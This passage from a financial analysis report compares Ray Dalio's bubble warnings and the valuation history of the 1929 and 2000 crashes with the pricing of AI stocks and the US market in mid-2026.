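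On the market as a whole, the firm sounded closer to Dalio. According to Hedgeweek's *Investors are underpricing risks behind AI-fuelled equity rally, warn Bridgewater CIOs*, Jensen and his two fellow investment chiefs told clients that growth expectations were approaching those of the dot-com bubble. The gauge's assumed-growth measure tracks something similar and read 100 in 2000, so it was probably already very high at the end of 2025.

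### The ratio of wealth to money

Dalio has a separate indicator that compares the value of assets with the money available to buy them. Business Today reported that in his essay of 20 November 2025 he divided the total value of US shares by the money supply, and that the ratio, at more than 400%, had also passed its 2021 peak.

IBTimes UK's *Ray Dalio Says US Facing Worse Than a Recession* gives a different version from the same year, with a ratio of wealth to money of about 8.5 to 1, similar to the peaks before the 1929 and 2000 crashes. The household figures in the November essay, $150 trillion of wealth and less than $5 trillion of cash, give a third ratio of more than 30 to 1. Wealth may mean shares, financial assets or everything that households own, and the definition of money evidently changes too, so each ratio is meaningful only when compared with its own earlier values.

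The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to how expensive shares are. If shares are worth $400 and there is $100 of money, the ratio is 4 to 1. If the central bank creates another $100 and share prices don't change, the ratio falls to 2 to 1, even though shares are just as expensive relative to profits. Dalio would say the ratio is meant to do this, because owners who need cash can then find it more easily. But that means the ratio measures how hard it might be to sell shares, not whether their prices are too high.

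Dalio does use it to forecast returns. His charts compare the ratio with share returns over the following ten years, and its November 2025 level implies returns in the low or middle single digits before inflation and around zero after it. He also told CNBC that in bubble territory "you get very low returns" over the next decade (Pringle, 2025, *‘Don’t sell just because there’s a bubble,’ says Ray Dalio*). The charts cover 1900 to 2024, only twelve separate decades, and the ratio was near its extremes at the start of very few of them, including one followed by the Great Depression. That is too little history for a precise forecast, although poor returns after very high prices are plausible on general grounds.

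On 20 November the ratio was above its 1929 level, but Dalio told CNBC the same day that his gauge was at about 80%. If the gauge now includes money supply, that component can't have much weight.

### What happened after the readings

Dalio warned from the start, in 2021, that using the gauge to time the top or bottom of a market would be precarious even if it were perfectly accurate, "which it is not". He claimed only that it was "a pretty good predictor" of shares' relative performance over the next three to five years, and he recommended combining it with other indicators for timing.

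The early evidence supports that claim. In 2021 Bridgewater grouped the companies it considered to be in a bubble into a basket of "bubble stocks" to track them. By May 2022 the basket had lost about a third of its value in a year and given back most of its gains since the start of the pandemic, while the S&P 500 was about flat over that year. According to The Irish Times' *Stocktake*, Dalio had described young technology companies such as Tesla as "clearly in an extreme bubble" in January 2022, so the warning was public before much of the fall. But this is one basket in one episode, over a period shorter than the three to five years Dalio had specified.

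The gauge was much less useful for the market as a whole. The S&P 500 kept rising for most of 2021, and when it began its 25% fall in January 2022, the reading had slipped from 77 to about 70, if those numbers are comparable. In May 2022, with the gauge at the 40th percentile, Dalio wrote that the readings "suggest that we're out of a bubble". He also warned that bubbles usually overshoot on the way down and that cheaper shares weren't necessarily a good buy. The market kept falling until October. The reassuring reading of early 2024 held up better, since shares rose strongly that year and the next. An investor who sold everything in February 2021 and never returned would have missed large gains. IANS reported that the S&P 500 set another record in October 2026, in the week Dalio told the Singapore conference that the AI bubble was close to bursting.

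The perfect scores for 1929 and 2000 are weaker evidence than they look. Dalio said in 2022 that he had described what makes a bubble about ten years earlier, which was long after both crashes. He chose measures he already associated with those bubbles, so their high scores are unsurprising. He also acknowledges that the data on new buyers and some other measures do not go back to 1929. For that year, he relies on accounts from the time to say that new buyers rushed in. The 100th percentile reading for 1929 must therefore rest on fewer measures than the reading for 2021.

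Nobody outside Bridgewater can check how much this matters. Each time Dalio published the separate readings, he said the gauge's construction was proprietary. Outsiders can't recompute the gauge, find out whether Bridgewater has revised its history, or test how it performed in the months when he published nothing. They can look up public figures on most of the six measures, but they can't combine these into a reading without knowing the statistics and weights Bridgewater uses.

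### Dalio's other warnings

Dalio's own record of forecasting crashes and recessions is longer and worse than the gauge's. The most embarrassing case came in 1981 and 1982, when he was sure that heavy debts and high interest rates would push the US into a depression, and argued this in newspapers, on television and before Congress. When Mexico defaulted in August 1982, he thought he had been proved right. But the Federal Reserve cut rates, and one of the great bull markets began. He later wrote, "Boy, was I wrong," in a passage quoted in A Wealth of Common Sense's *Predicting a Financial Crisis*.

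A decade later he made much the same mistake. Hedge Fund Alpha describes an October 1992 Barron's article in which Dalio argued that the US was already in a depression and that growth would stop over the next few years. Instead, the economy boomed in the 1990s.

Advisor Perspectives (2025) lists Dalio's more recent warnings. In March 2015 he thought the Federal Reserve might repeat its error of 1937, when the US fell back into recession before it had fully recovered from the Depression. In January 2016 he saw a 75-year debt cycle ending. In September 2018 he again drew a comparison with 1937 and expected a downturn in about two years, and in January 2019 he saw a significant risk of recession. A recession did come in 2020, but the pandemic caused it, so nobody can tell whether his reasoning would have proved correct. In October 2022 he warned of a "perfect storm" for the economy, the same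 month the stock market hit its low.

But Dalio correctly predicted the 2008 financial crisis, and that forecast made his name. A Wealth of Common Sense points out that his failed forecasts did little damage to Bridgewater's returns, and suggests that the firm's rules-based models matter more to its investing than anyone's opinion about the economy.

Most of these warnings were about debt and recession rather than overpriced shares, so they don't directly test his view of AI stocks. They do show how readily he compares the present with the 1930s, as he did again in 2026. They also suggest that his public warnings don't always follow his gauge. He gave the "perfect storm" warning five months after the gauge had fallen to the 40th percentile and he had written that the market was out of its bubble.

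## Prices, interest rates and share issuance before the crashes of 1929 and 2000

Dalio's two standard examples of a burst bubble, 1929 and 2000, both followed booms in new technology, the latter in computers and the internet. His gauge read 100 for both. The gauge is not public, but the records of prices, interest rates and new shares are.

The usual measure of share prices over such long periods is the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, which the Yale economist Robert Shiller helped develop. It divides the price of the S&P 500, or of its predecessor, by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years, so one unusually good or bad year has little effect. Shiller (2025) gives peaks of 32.6 in September 1929 and 47.2 on 24 March 2000. The 2000 figure is for a single day, but Shiller's monthly series also peaked far above the 1929 level, at about 44 in December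 1999.

### Prices and profits in the 1920s

*Bubbles and Busts*, by the economic historian Eugene White (2004), compares the two booms using Shiller's data. From 1925 to 1929, earnings per share rose by 35% after inflation and share prices by 138%. From 1995 to 2000, earnings rose by 30% and prices by 173%. Shiller's annual prices are for January, so these figures miss the last months of both booms. The 1920s figures support Dalio's claim that profits did not keep up with share prices in that decade, although profits did grow quickly.

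The technology of the 1920s lived up to expectations. White cites the economist Robert Gordon's estimates that output for a given amount of labour and capital grew 1.42% a year from 1913 to 1928 and 1.90% a year from 1928 to 1950, the fastest of any period Gordon studied. Gordon credits electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and mass communications. Yet the Dow Jones Industrial Average took until November 1954 to return to its 1929 peak. This is probably the best historical support for Dalio's view that people can be right about an invention and still lose money on the shares.

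### Interest rates and brokers' loans

The Federal Reserve's policy rate at the time was the discount rate, which it charged banks that borrowed from it. According to Financial History (2019), the Fed cut this rate from 4% to 3.5% in August 1927, which made credit even easier for share buyers to get. It then raised the rate to 6% in four steps between January 1928 and August 1929, according to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank. The rate reached 5% in 1928, but shares still returned 39% after inflation that year, according to White's figures.

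To stop the speculation, the Federal Reserve Board in Washington wanted to refuse credit to banks that lent to speculators, while the New York Fed wanted to raise the discount rate for everybody, according to *Stock Market Crash of 1929* by Richardson, Komai and colleagues. The Board turned down several of New York's requests in 1929 before agreeing to 6% in August. The economist Irving Fisher thought the delay was a mistake. He argued in his 1930 book *The stock market crash* that a 6% discount rate would have been close to market rates and therefore effective. At 5%, banks could still borrow cheaply from the Fed and lend at a profit.

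Buyers typically put down 10% of a share's price and borrowed the rest through their brokers. Much of the money came from companies and individuals, whom the Federal Reserve Board could not discipline. According to *The stock market crash*, brokers' loans from such lenders rose from $1.6 billion at the end of 1927 to $3.4 billion at the end of 1928. Higher interest rates made this lending more attractive, so the Fed's policy may have drawn in some of the credit it was meant to discourage.

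The size of buyers' loans seems to explain the forced sales in the 1929 crash better than the interest on them does. Dalio blames the crash on debt payments that exceeded the income from the shares, but many buyers had probably been in that position for more than a year. Suppose somebody bought a $100 share with $10 of their own and $90 borrowed at 8%. They paid $7.20 a year in interest and received $3.90 in dividends, at the average yield for 1929. The $3.30 annual shortfall hardly mattered while prices were rising by a third or more. But a 10% fall in the price wiped out the buyer's $10, and on 28 October 1929 the Dow fell by nearly 13%.

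### The investment trusts

Many of the new shares in the 1920s came from investment trusts, which sold their own shares and invested the proceeds in other companies. White counts 40 trusts in 1921 and 750 in 1929. In the first nine months of 1929, companies and trusts issued $8.4 billion of new securities, including bonds as well as shares, according to *The stock market crash*. That was about 14% of national income over the same months. Brokers' loans grew by $1.7 billion in those months, or about 20% of the value of new issues, compared with 7% of new issues in the previous five years.

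The trusts are an awkward example of share supply ending a bubble. When a trust sells $100 of new shares and buys existing ones with the money, the total that other investors have to hold doesn't change, whereas a car maker that sells $100 of new shares to build a factory leaves them with $100 more. A trust's new shares would put downward pressure on prices only to the extent that it kept the money in cash, lent it out, or bought shares newly issued by others.

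Investment trusts are better evidence of buyers who did not check prices. The economists De Long and Shleifer point out that trusts traded far above the market value of their holdings in 1929. A trust's holdings are easier to value than a company's future profits, and investors could have bought the same shares for less on the stock exchange.

### The fall after September 1929

The Dow peaked at 381 on 3 September 1929, a few weeks after the last rate rise. It lost nearly 13% on 28 October and nearly 12% the next day, and by 13 November it was at 199. After a partial recovery, it fell to 41 on 8 July 1932, 89% below its peak. The broader forerunner of the S&P 500 fell 85%, measured at month-ends, and did not return to its peak until November 1953. These figures exclude dividends, so investors who reinvested theirs recovered years earlier.

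Smaller companies' shares stopped rising first. White also gives an index that counts every company on the New York Stock Exchange equally, and it peaked in February 1929. During the last seven months of the boom, only larger companies' shares were still rising on average.

### Were the prices of 1929 unreasonable?

Fisher is remembered mostly for saying, two weeks before the crash, that shares had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". His reasons were respectable, since earnings had risen strongly and he expected companies to keep gaining from research and better management.

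Some later economists have defended the prices too. In 1975, Gerald Sirkin calculated how much growth was needed to justify the prices of the Dow companies. Their shares had sold for 12 to 15 times earnings before the boom, and the median reached 20.4 at the peak. With a required return of 9%, the peak median was fair if earnings kept growing for another ten years at 8.9% a year, their rate from 1925 to 1929. But growth during a few boom years is a poor guide to growth over the next ten, and White notes that if Sirkin had used the rate from 1927 to 1929 instead, his method would have justified every price-earnings ratio he examined.

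Barrie Wigmore, who studied individual shares in detail, came to the opposite conclusion. He found that shares sold for an average of 30 times 1929 earnings, compared with 10 to 20 times before the boom, and that many sold for 30 to 50 times earnings. He thought such prices made sense only if buyers expected them to rise further.

Glen Donaldson and Mark Kamstra offered a more sophisticated defence of the boom. They fitted a statistical model to dividends from before 1920 and used it to forecast what shares should have been worth in later years. The forecasts rose and fell much as actual prices did, so the boom might have been a reasonable response to dividends. White points out that their estimate of fair value peaks after the market does. The model may simply be extending recent dividends into the future, and investors in the summer of 1929 had not yet seen the dividends paid after that.

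In 1928 and 1929, the interest rate on brokers' loans, which were secured by shares, rose unusually far above other short-term rates. Lenders should charge more for such loans when a crash looks more likely. In *Was there a bubble in the 1929 Stock Market?*, Rappoport and White used the gap between the rates to estimate the size of the bubble and the chance of its bursting, and found that the gap behaved as it should in a bubble. Lenders may also have charged more simply because so many people wanted to borrow, or because the Fed was pressing banks to stop lending.

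Brokers seem to have been nervous as well. Memberships of the New York Stock Exchange could be bought and sold, and their price normally rose with share prices and trading volume. According to *Anticipating the Stock Market Crash of 1929*, memberships returned about 20% less than expected in the months before the crash. In 1928 A. P. Giannini, the head of what became Bank of America, called his bank's share price unwarranted, and the managers of Canadian Marconi and Brooklyn Edison also said their companies' shares were overvalued.

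This evidence is more persuasive than the growth calculations because it doesn't depend on an economist's choice of growth rate. It suggests that well-informed people feared share prices would fall, but it can't show whether they were right about value, since prices might have fallen much less without the Depression. De Long and Shleifer describe the rival view that investors in 1929 had good reasons for optimism, and good reasons to revise their beliefs as the Depression approached. White concedes that no statistical test can distinguish a bubble from good news that economists have failed to measure.

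### The Federal Reserve, the crash and the Depression

Historians also disagree about whether the Fed caused the crash, and the argument that it did is mainly indirect. Under the gold standard, higher US rates forced other central banks to raise theirs, and Richardson and colleagues write that tight money tipped economies around the world into recession. The US economy had begun to shrink by the summer of 1929, so investors had reason to expect lower profits before they started selling.

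The economic historian Harold Bierman puts more weight on the attempt by prominent people and the press to stop speculators, which he argues was one of the main causes of the crash. He also argues that investment trusts, utility holding companies and borrowing had driven utility shares especially high, and adds that historians have reached no consensus. The August 1929 rate rise was less severe than it looks, because the Fed simultaneously made it cheaper for banks to raise cash by selling it short-term trade bills. Share prices kept rising for several weeks afterwards. The rate rises probably contributed to the crash by helping to bring on the recession, but they were a poor guide to its timing, because the first came 19 months before share prices peaked.

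The 1929 crash was only one cause of the Great Depression. Frightened households put off buying cars and other expensive goods, and manufacturers laid off workers. But Richardson and colleagues write that these effects faded within months, and that a recovery seemed close by the autumn of 1930. Then waves of banks failed. Depositors lost their savings, surviving banks cut their lending, and the money supply shrank by about 30%. During the crash itself, the New York Fed had supplied banks with cash, and the large New York banks had stayed open.

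In the crash of 1987, the Dow fell 30% in three months, about as fast as in 1929, but it was back at its peak by July 1989, without a recession in between. In July 1931, the same length of time after the 1929 peak, the Dow was still down 64%.

### Prices before the crash of 2000

By 2000 the S&P 500 cost about 29 times its companies' annual earnings, and its dividend yield had fallen to 1.1%. Under the dividend formula, a yield that low requires either very fast growth or investors who accept a very low return. John Heaton and Deborah Lucas applied the formula to 1998, when shares cost 48 times their dividends. Earnings had grown by an average of 1.4% a year after inflation since 1872. To justify the 1998 price, they would have had to grow by 2.9% a year if investors required a 5% return, or by 4.9% if they required 7%. The same calculation at the 2000 yield gives 3.9% or 5.9%.

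Optimists answered that shares had become safer and that investors should accept a lower return. In their 1999 book *The Dow 36,000*, James Glassman and Kevin Hassett argued that shares were already worth two to four times their price, and guessed that the market would take three to five years to reach that level. Three years later the Dow was about a third below its peak. John Campbell and Tuomo Vuolteenaho later estimated that dividend growth and risk justified a dividend yield of 3.3% at the end of 1999. The actual yield was 1.2%, so by their estimate shares cost nearly three times what they should have.

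Internet stocks were more extreme, and many had no price-earnings ratio because the companies were losing money. Ofek and Richardson, in *DotCom Mania*, cite their earlier finding that internet share prices implied earnings growth several times as fast as that of the fastest-growing 2% of companies over the previous 40 years. By February 2000, the sector had returned more than 1,000% in two years and made up 6% of the value of all US shares.

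Few investors in the internet boom can have been thinking about distant profits. Schultz (2006), in *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares*, calculates that about 3% of all internet shares changed hands every day. Only about a fifth of the shares were available to the public, so the average holder sold after about seven trading days.

### The rate rises of 1999 and 2000

The Fed raised its policy rate six times between June 1999 and May 2000, from 4.75% to 6.5%. The first three rises only reversed the cuts it had made in autumn 1998. Ofek and Richardson's index of internet stocks rose from 200 to 830 in the year to 30 November 1999, and stood at 1,030 on 1 March 2000, after the Fed's fourth rate rise. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite peaked on 10 March, when the policy rate was only one percentage point higher than before the first rise.

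The Fed was raising rates when the market peaked in 2000, as it was in 1929, but the increase was modest. Some economists think rates had been much too low. White describes a model by Stephen Cecchetti and colleagues in which a central bank that took share prices into account would have set the policy rate at 10.35% in 1997, instead of the actual 5.5%.

### IPOs and the end of the lock-ups

Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, who keeps the standard record of US IPOs, counts 476 in 1999, which raised $64.7 billion, and 380 in 2000, which raised $64.8 billion (Ritter, 2026, *Initial Public Offerings*). The number fell to 80 in 2001. New shares rose by an average of 71% on their first day of trading in 1999 and 56% in 2000, compared with 15% from 1990 to 1998. In the first quarter of 2000, the shares of 48 companies doubled on their first day. About three quarters of the companies that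 listed in 1999 and four fifths of those that listed in 2000 were losing money.

The number of IPOs alone would have been a misleading signal. It peaked in 1996, when 677 companies listed, and the market then rose for more than three years. The amount raised, the first-day gains and the proportion of loss-making companies would all have given a later warning.

Ritter's data also show that the companies that listed in 1999 sold shares to the public for only $65 billion but were worth $652 billion at the end of their first day of trading. The shares they had sold accounted for about $102 billion of that value. The remaining $550 billion belonged mostly to founders, employees and early investors, and lock-ups usually stopped them from selling for six months.

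Those lock-ups ended around the time the market peaked. Schultz estimates that more than $200 billion of internet shares became free to trade between December 1999 and March 2000. Ofek and Richardson put the total at almost $300 billion by the summer, and think this supply burst the bubble. They argue that, as in Hong and colleagues' model, optimists set the prices until insiders, many of them less optimistic, gained the right to sell.

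Ofek and Richardson studied 305 internet IPOs. A typical stock fell by 4.1% relative to the internet index in the five days up to the end of its lock-up, and insiders kept selling for at least six months afterwards. The two researchers put the long-run loss at as much as a third for lock-ups that ended before the crash, but most of that reflects stocks no longer outperforming the index. A typical stock beat the index by 0.23% a day in the six months before its lock-up ended and roughly matched it in the six months afterwards. Insiders' sales may have stopped these stocks from outperforming, but on average the sales did not push prices down relative to the rest of the sector.

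Schultz tested whether a new supply of shares caused the crash. Internet stocks lost 58% of their value, or nearly $700 billion, between 10 March and 17 April 2000. If new supply was the cause, stocks still under lock-up should have fallen least, but they fell by 61%. Stocks whose lock-ups were just ending also fell by 61%, and those whose lock-ups had ended months earlier fell by 54%.

He also considered whether sales of unlocked shares could have lowered prices across the sector, since investors might treat one internet stock as a substitute for another. Daily returns were only weakly related to the number of lock-ups ending, and not noticeably related to new share offerings. At most, the lock-ups explained about 13 percentage points of the 58% fall, and an estimate using only pre-crash data gave 7. The fall in the overall market explained about 42 points, because internet stocks moved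 roughly two and a half times as much as the average share. The published version, Schultz (2008), adds that growth stocks did particularly badly. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* also reports little evidence that lock-ups caused the reversal. It traces the turn to professional investors, who bought until just before the peak and then sold quickly while individuals kept buying.

Schultz's evidence on the crash as a whole is stronger, because Ofek and Richardson's theory does not easily explain why stocks with no new supply fell just as far. Still, Schultz's tests might miss a slow build-up of supply, and blaming the internet collapse on the wider market does not explain why the wider market fell. Both sides agree that an individual stock tends to fall when its own lock-up ends, but this effect is much smaller than the one Dalio has in mind.

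### The fall and the mild recession

Based on month-end values, the Nasdaq fell 74% between March 2000 and October 2002, the S&P 500 46% and the Dow 34%. Fortune (2021) notes that people who bought the S&P 500 at its peak needed 13 years to break even, though the index was briefly above its old high in 2007. The Nasdaq took until 2015 to regain its peak.

The recession that followed the 2000 crash lasted eight months, from March to November 2001, and output barely fell. Shares had been more expensive than in 1929, so prices before a crash are a poor guide to the harm that follows. The Fed cut its policy rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, and there was no wave of bank failures. Shareholders, rather than banks, bore most of the losses.

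### Booms without a crash

People remember 1929 and 2000 because the market crashed. Studying those years can show which conditions existed before the two crashes, but not how often the same conditions occur without a crash. Measuring that requires a statistical study of all the times when shares were expensive, interest rates were rising or companies were selling a lot of stock.

High share prices and rising interest rates have also been followed by large gains. The Fed doubled its policy rate from 3% to 6% between February 1994 and February 1995, a bigger rise than before either crash, and shares returned 27% after inflation in 1995. Shares already looked expensive at the end of 1994. White describes a forecast by Owen Lamont, based on dividends and earnings, that they would do slightly worse than Treasury bills over the next five years, but they had one of their best five-year runs on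 record. The Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, warned of "irrational exuberance" in 1996, more than three years before the peak.

A high CAPE has also misled people, including its co-inventor, Robert Shiller. Equitable Growth's *Under What Circumstances Should You Worry* (2014) quotes his warning that the ratio was above 25, a level it had passed only around 1929, 1999 and 2007, each time before a major fall. The S&P 500 more than doubled over the next seven years. According to Carlson's *Yes Stocks Are Overvalued. But by How Much?* (2019), the ratio had passed 30 only three times by July 2019, and the third time was not followed by a crash like those of 1929 or 2000.

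Crashes can also come without a boom. White lists 15 major US crashes in the twentieth century, and only those of 1929, 1946, 1987 and 2000 followed a long rise in prices. The long rises of the 1950s and early 1960s worried few people at the time, and historians seldom call them bubbles.

### Benchmark figures

The figures for 1929 and 2000 still help show how extreme a later market is. The falls and recovery dates in the table do not account for dividends or inflation. Falls are based on month-end prices except where marked.

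| | 1929 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE at the peak | 32.6 | about 44 (monthly), 47.2 (daily) |
| Rise in real share prices | 138% (1925–1929) | 173% (1995–2000) |
| Rise in real earnings | 35% (1925–1929) | 30% (1995–2000) |
| Dividend yield | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Policy rate | 3.5% to 6% (January 1928 to August 1929) | 4.75% to 6.5% (June 1999 to May 2000) |
| Time from first rate rise to peak | 19 months (Dow) | 8 months (Nasdaq) |
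| New issues | $8.4 billion of shares and bonds in nine months | 856 IPOs raising $129 billion in 1999 and 2000 |
| Fall in the S&P 500 or its forerunner | 85% | 46% |
| Fall in another leading index | 89% (Dow, daily) | 74% (Nasdaq) |
| Return to the old peak | 1953 (S&P forerunner), 1954 (Dow) | 2007 briefly, then 2013 (S&P 500); 2015 (Nasdaq) |
| Economy afterwards | Great Depression, with mass bank failures | eight-month recession |

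## How expensive AI stocks and the US market were in mid-2026

In mid-2026 US shares looked extremely expensive on one common measure and ordinary on another. The CAPE, which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years, was higher than at any time except around the peak of the dot-com boom. The forward price-earnings ratio, which uses the earnings analysts expect over the next twelve months, was close to its five-year average. The two measures differed because profits had grown so quickly that expected earnings were well above the ten-year average.

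### The CAPE

Advisor Perspectives (2026) calculates from Shiller's data that the CAPE was 39.5 in June 2026, against a historical average of 17.8. Only about 1% of past readings were higher. The June figure was a fifth above the 1929 peak of 32.6 and a tenth below the monthly record of 44.2, set in December 1999. In a Bloomberg interview on 3 June, almost two months before the podcast, Dalio put the market close to, but not at, its 1929 and 2000 levels. The CAPE was consistent with his comparison to 2000, but it was already above its 1929 peak.

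Other readings from the same summer are slightly higher. The data page *Shiller PE Ratio* (2026) had the CAPE at 41.43 on 12 June, and an article on the trading platform Webull gave 40.91 for July, the highest since August 2000. The readings probably differ because some sources use one day's price and others a month's average, and because estimates vary for profits that companies had not yet reported.

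Shiller uses the ratio to forecast returns over ten years. In early 2026, when the CAPE was 39.9, Shiller and Black (2026) forecast in *Quarterly Review and Outlook Using the CAPE Ratio* that US shares would return 1.3% a year before inflation. By their spring issue, war with Iran had unsettled the markets and the CAPE had fallen to 36.5, so they raised the forecast to 3.2%. The June reading of 39.5 would lower the forecast to about 1.5%.

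These forecasts are very uncertain. Shiller and Black's 95% range in the spring ran from a loss of 5.9% a year to a gain of 12.4% a year, which would turn $100 into anywhere from $54 to $322 after ten years. A high CAPE is a reason to expect lower returns, but a wide range of returns remains possible even over a decade.

One objection to the CAPE is that accounting rules inflate it. US companies must deduct research spending from profits immediately, even though the research may pay off for years, whereas they spread the cost of a factory over its lifetime. Research-heavy companies therefore report lower profits than their 1929 predecessors would have, which raises the CAPE. The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 paper by Dino Palazzo, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, who blames the ratio's false alarms since the 1990s on this rule and on large one-off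 write-downs. Palazzo finds that a corrected version predicts returns well again. The accounting problem is real, but the correction was designed after the false alarms, so its success over that period is weaker evidence than forecasts made in advance would be.

A second objection to the CAPE is that ten-year averages are out of date when profits are growing fast. In June the market traded at 25.3 times its latest annual earnings, which were about 56% above their ten-year average. Profits were also roughly 50% above their average in 2000, when the market traded at about 29 times annual earnings and the CAPE was about 44. Investors who dismissed the CAPE for that reason lost a lot of money.

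### The forward ratio

The financial data company FactSet publishes the forward price-to-earnings ratio of the S&P 500 in its weekly report, *Earnings Insight*. The ratio hardly changed over the summer and was 19.6 in the 28 August issue (Butters, 2026), compared with a five-year average of 19.9 and a ten-year average of 19.0.

| Date in 2026 | Forward price-earnings ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|
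| 26 June | 20.1 | Butters |
| 30 June | 20.4 | Butters |
| 10 July | 20.5 | FactSet |
| 31 July | 19.6 | Butters |
| 7 August | 20.0 | FactSet |
| 28 August | 19.6 | Butters |

*SP500 CAPE at 40* (2026), from the economics blog Econbrowser, put the ratio at about 24 at the height of the dot-com boom and 22 in January 2026. On this measure, US shares became cheaper over the first eight months of 2026.

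US stocks became cheaper relative to expected earnings because analysts raised their profit forecasts faster than share prices rose. Between 30 June and 28 August, the S&P 500 gained 3.1%, while expected earnings for the next twelve months rose 7.4%. Companies had just reported second-quarter profits 52% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth since 2021.

Two companies account for much of that number. Alphabet, Google's parent, earned $9.11 a share when analysts had expected $2.88, because its profit included $98 billion of gains, mainly on shares it owns and has not sold. Amazon earned $5.75 a share, compared with an expected $1.82, because of $53.4 billion of gains, mainly from its investments in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. Without the two companies, profits in the index grew by 33.8%.

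These gains are an example of what Dalio means by wealth that is not money. When investors put a higher value on Anthropic, Amazon reports the increase as profit. Amazon's shares then look cheaper relative to earnings, although its customers have not paid it any more money. If Anthropic's value fell, Amazon would report a loss, and its shares would look more expensive just as investors were losing confidence in AI.

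The gains also make the summer's forecasts look more optimistic than they were. Butters reported at the end of July that analysts had raised their estimate of 2026 earnings for the index from $340.49 to $351.33 during the month. Their third-quarter estimate rose only from $88.67 to $88.95, so almost all of the increase in the full-year estimate came from profits that companies had already reported. The small third-quarter increase was still better than usual, since analysts normally cut their estimates in the first month of a quarter.

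Whether the forward ratio is reassuring depends mostly on profit margins, the share of sales that companies keep as profit. The S&P 500's margin reached 17.0% in the second quarter, or 15.1% without Alphabet and Amazon. Either would be the highest since FactSet's records began in 2009, and the five-year average is 12.4%. If margins fell from 15.1% to that average and sales stayed the same, profits would fall by 18%. An equal fall in the coming year's expected earnings would raise the forward ratio from 19.6 to about 24, the same as at the dot-com peak. Analysts instead forecast that earnings would grow by 14.4% in 2027 and sales by 8.9%, which would require margins to widen further.

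Some investors use the PEG ratio, which divides the price-earnings ratio by expected earnings growth. Real Investment Advice's *Market Valuation* (2026) contrasts a PEG that makes stocks look cheap with a CAPE of 41. The PEG depends heavily on the year chosen. Using FactSet's figures, it is about 0.6 with the 2026 growth forecast of 31.2% and about 1.4 with the 2027 forecast. It also relies on analysts' optimism twice, in their forecasts of profits and of profit growth.

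### The equity risk premium

A high price-earnings ratio is easier to justify when bonds pay little. One estimate of the equity risk premium takes the earnings yield (the inverse of the CAPE, or earnings as a percentage of price) and subtracts the inflation-adjusted Treasury yield. GuruFocus' *Shiller PE* gives 1.49% for 15 April 2026, a small reward for the risk of owning shares. A rise in the CAPE from 36.5 to 39.5 lowers the earnings yield from about 2.7% to 2.5%, so the premium was probably a little smaller by June unless bond yields had fallen.

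The premium was smaller still in 2000. Econbrowser calculated in February that the inflation-adjusted ten-year yield was about 1.8 percentage points lower than just before 2000. Shares were also slightly cheaper than at the 1999 peak. Together, these differences imply that the premium was about two points higher in early 2026 than at the end of the dot-com boom, when it must have been below zero by this measure. This is the best argument that 2026 was less extreme than 2000, but it would weaken if bond yields kept rising.

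The measure also tends to be too pessimistic in a boom if recent profit growth lasts, because it estimates the return on a share from average profits over the past ten years. The forward ratio of 19.6, which is based on analysts' forecasts, gives an earnings yield of 5.1%, twice as high. Investors who trust those forecasts can therefore see a comfortable premium in a market where Shiller's measure shows almost none.

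### AI stocks and the rest of the index

The S&P 500 also contains banks, oil companies and hospital chains, so its average is a limited measure of how expensive AI stocks are. FactSet divides the index into eleven sectors. Nvidia, Microsoft and the memory-chip maker Micron are in information technology, Alphabet is in communication services, and Amazon is in consumer discretionary, whose other members are mostly shops, carmakers and other consumer businesses.

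On 28 August industrials, which include manufacturers and airlines, had the highest forward ratio of any sector, at 24.1. Consumer discretionary was second at 23.6, so information technology's ratio was no higher than 23.6. Technology shares as a group therefore cost less relative to expected profits than industrial shares. In 2000, by contrast, many internet companies had no profits to compare with their prices.

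The technology sector's profits were 75.3% higher than a year earlier, and its chip companies' profits were 142% higher. The sector's profit margin was 32.3%, compared with 25.2% a year earlier and a five-year average of 25.6%. If the margin fell back to that average, profits would fall by about a fifth, and the sector's forward price-to-earnings ratio could rise from 23.6, if it was that high, to nearly 30. An investor therefore can't conclude much from a moderate ratio unless the margins will last.

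The large technology companies also account for a growing share of the index's profits. Second-quarter earnings grew by 118.5% at the "Magnificent 7", which include Alphabet and Amazon, and by 31.8% at the other 493 companies. Overall growth was 52%, which implies that the seven's share of profits rose from about 23% a year earlier to about 33%. Nearly all of this increase was due to the investment gains. If Alphabet and Amazon had earned only what analysts expected, the seven's share would have been about 24%.

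Profits at the 493 companies in the index outside the Magnificent Seven grew by 31.8%, the fastest rate since 2021, which counts against the idea that seven companies were responsible for the market's growth. Some of the increase was unrelated to AI. Energy companies' profits rose by 146%, mainly because oil cost 45% more than a year earlier. But some of the 493 depended on AI spending as much as Nvidia did, including Micron, which was among the five largest contributors to the index's growth. A fall in the seven companies' shares would still hurt every index fund, because they already made up more than a quarter of the index by value in early 2024.

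### How much growth a price assumes

Nvidia earned $2.22 a share, excluding investment gains, in the quarter it reported on 26 August. Four such quarters would make $8.88. A hypothetical price of 23.6 times that amount, the upper limit for the average technology share, would be about $210. For a buyer at that price to earn 9% a year, ignoring dividends, the share would have to be worth about $496 after ten years. If it then sold for 19 times earnings, the market's ten-year average, Nvidia would have to be earning about $26 a share.

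Earnings would have to grow by about 11.4% a year, almost tripling in a decade. Nvidia has recently grown much faster. *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue rose by 73% in the fourth quarter of its previous financial year. The US chip industry's profits multiplied by 2.4 in the year to mid-2026. By this comparison, the price implies a sharp slowdown in growth.

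The calculation is much less favourable if earnings of $8.88 a share are too high a starting point. If new competitors halved Nvidia's profits to $4.44 a share, earnings would have to grow about 19% a year for ten years to reach $26. Few companies of any size have managed that. Gerald Sirkin's defence of 1929 prices has the same weakness, because it relied on earnings that collapsed soon afterwards.

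### Three views of the same ratios

Grantham and the financial historian Edward Chancellor found in January 2026 that share prices were higher relative to companies' book value and long-run earnings than at any time except 1929, 1972, 1999–2000 and 2021 (Lichtenberg). By Shiller's CAPE alone, shares had been more expensive only during the dot-com bubble. Grantham thinks investors are mistakenly "double-counting prosperity" (Lichtenberg). Profits are unusually high in good times, so a careful buyer would pay a lower multiple of them, but investors assume the good times will continue and pay a higher one.

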